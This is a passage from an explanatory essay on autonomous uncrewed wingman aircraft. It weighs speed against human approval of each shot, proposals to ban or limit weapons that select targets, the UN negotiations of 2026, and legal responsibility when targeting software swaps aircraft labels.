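The eight-missile example is less of a problem than it looks, because the pilot could approve firing at all eight as a group. Missiles also have nobody on board, so a mistake about one is less likely to kill someone than a mistake about an aircraft. The case for speed is therefore strongest for missiles, where the moral objection to firing without approval of each shot is weakest. Against crewed aircraft, the software may cause some of the time pressure by reporting late. In the interception, earlier reporting would have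 given the pilot 240 seconds instead of 60.

A pilot can select a target before the wingman enters a jammed area. Holding fire is also less risky with an uncrewed aircraft, since the air force may lose the wingman but not a pilot. But the people on the tanker may still need the wingman to fire. Even Cropsey, who told the same conference that he wants decisions at "light speed" compared with events around them, warned against "reckless driving", according to Trevithick.

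### Machines that select people

Others hold that a machine should never select a human being as a target, however accurate it is. They argue that killing someone requires another person to consider that life and take responsibility for ending it, and that software only matches a pattern of sensor data. It may fail to recognise that a soldier is surrendering in a way the designers didn't foresee, or is too badly wounded to fight. A lower error rate doesn't answer their objection, because they object to how the decision is made as well as to the result.

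The best reply is that death at long range is already impersonal. To a pilot 40 km away, an enemy aircraft is a symbol on a screen, whether a human or software chose it as a target. If software made fewer mistakes, requiring humans to choose targets would lead to the deaths of people who were never lawful targets. Supporters of a ban can answer that a pilot can at least stop and wonder who is inside the aircraft, and that nobody has shown that software makes fewer mistakes in combat.

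The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would affect wingmen less than one might expect, because a wingman that attacks fighters targets aircraft. But most fighters have a pilot inside, and if the objection is to a machine selecting a person for death, it seems to apply to pilots too. A ban limited to weapons aimed at people on foot would be easier to apply but would abandon the principle for people in aircraft and vehicles.

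Some campaigners also object to software that only proposes targets. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counts "AI in the targeting cycle" as part of autonomous weapons technology (quoted in Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The interception supports that concern because, although the software never fired without permission, it did most of the target selection.

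### Limits on place, time and type of target

A third group would accept some weapons that select their own targets, but only with limits on where, for how long and against what kinds of target they can be used. The ICRC takes this position on weapons it would not ban outright. A commander can take time to set these limits, consulting maps, lawyers and traffic data, and they still apply when the link fails.

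Limits on where and when the wingman could fire would have helped in the interception, because they do not depend on identifying the target correctly. If the commander had barred the wingman from firing in any area with civilian flight routes, the jet would have been safe however the software classified it. A 20-minute limit would have reduced the chance of a civilian aircraft turning up. Limiting targets to "hostile fighters" would not have helped, because the software had already labelled the jet as one.

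People who want faster weapons object that enemies will stay outside the permitted area or attack after the permitted time ends. Supporters of a ban worry that governments will set too large an area. Both objections are reasons to debate particular limits, and the airliner calculation in the previous section shows how a commander could compare those limits.

Governments have not agreed on any of this. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument, according to an ICRC statement quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Geneva conference on the conventional weapons treaty ended on 21 November with a two-year mandate to "elaborate" an instrument, which may or may not be binding. Løvold reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called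 the result a "significant achievement", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

### Who is responsible when a wingman misreads a lawful order?

In another version of the interception, the contact really is an enemy fighter. The pilot lawfully orders the wingman to attack it, but before launch the fighter's path crosses that of a business jet. The software swaps the two aircraft's labels, and the missile hits the business jet.

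The pilot gave a lawful order and would normally be guilty of a war crime only if they acted with intent or knowledge, which a pilot with no reason to expect a swap did not have. The answer might be different if the pilot had ignored a warning on the display that the tracks were crossing, although even that might be negligence and not a crime.

The commander has a separate duty to take precautions, so investigators would ask whether the commander knew about swapped labels and still sent the wingman into mixed traffic. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. That rule is hard to apply here because software can't commit a crime, so the commander would have to be judged on their own choices.

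The maker may know the most about the fault. Suppose its simulations swap labels in one crossing out of 200. Most pilots would never see a swap, but a campaign with 1,000 crossings would produce about five. A maker that hid the figure would deserve much of the blame. In the United States, though, victims may find it hard to sue. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), military suppliers have a defence against claims over a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

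A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not an individual is proven guilty. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaks the law of armed conflict, so any payment may be voluntary. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and killed all 290 people on board. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

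Hepworth and colleagues argue that a chain of responsibility always exists, because people decide to build, approve and deploy each system. This is true, but everyone in the chain may have acted reasonably on what they knew. If so, the state can compensate the families, but a court may have nobody it could fairly punish. Before the flight, an air force could at least decide who is responsible for the swap rate, who for the choice of airspace and who for the approval. It would also have to record the pilot's screen so that investigators could tell whether the wingman misread the order or the pilot approved the wrong target.
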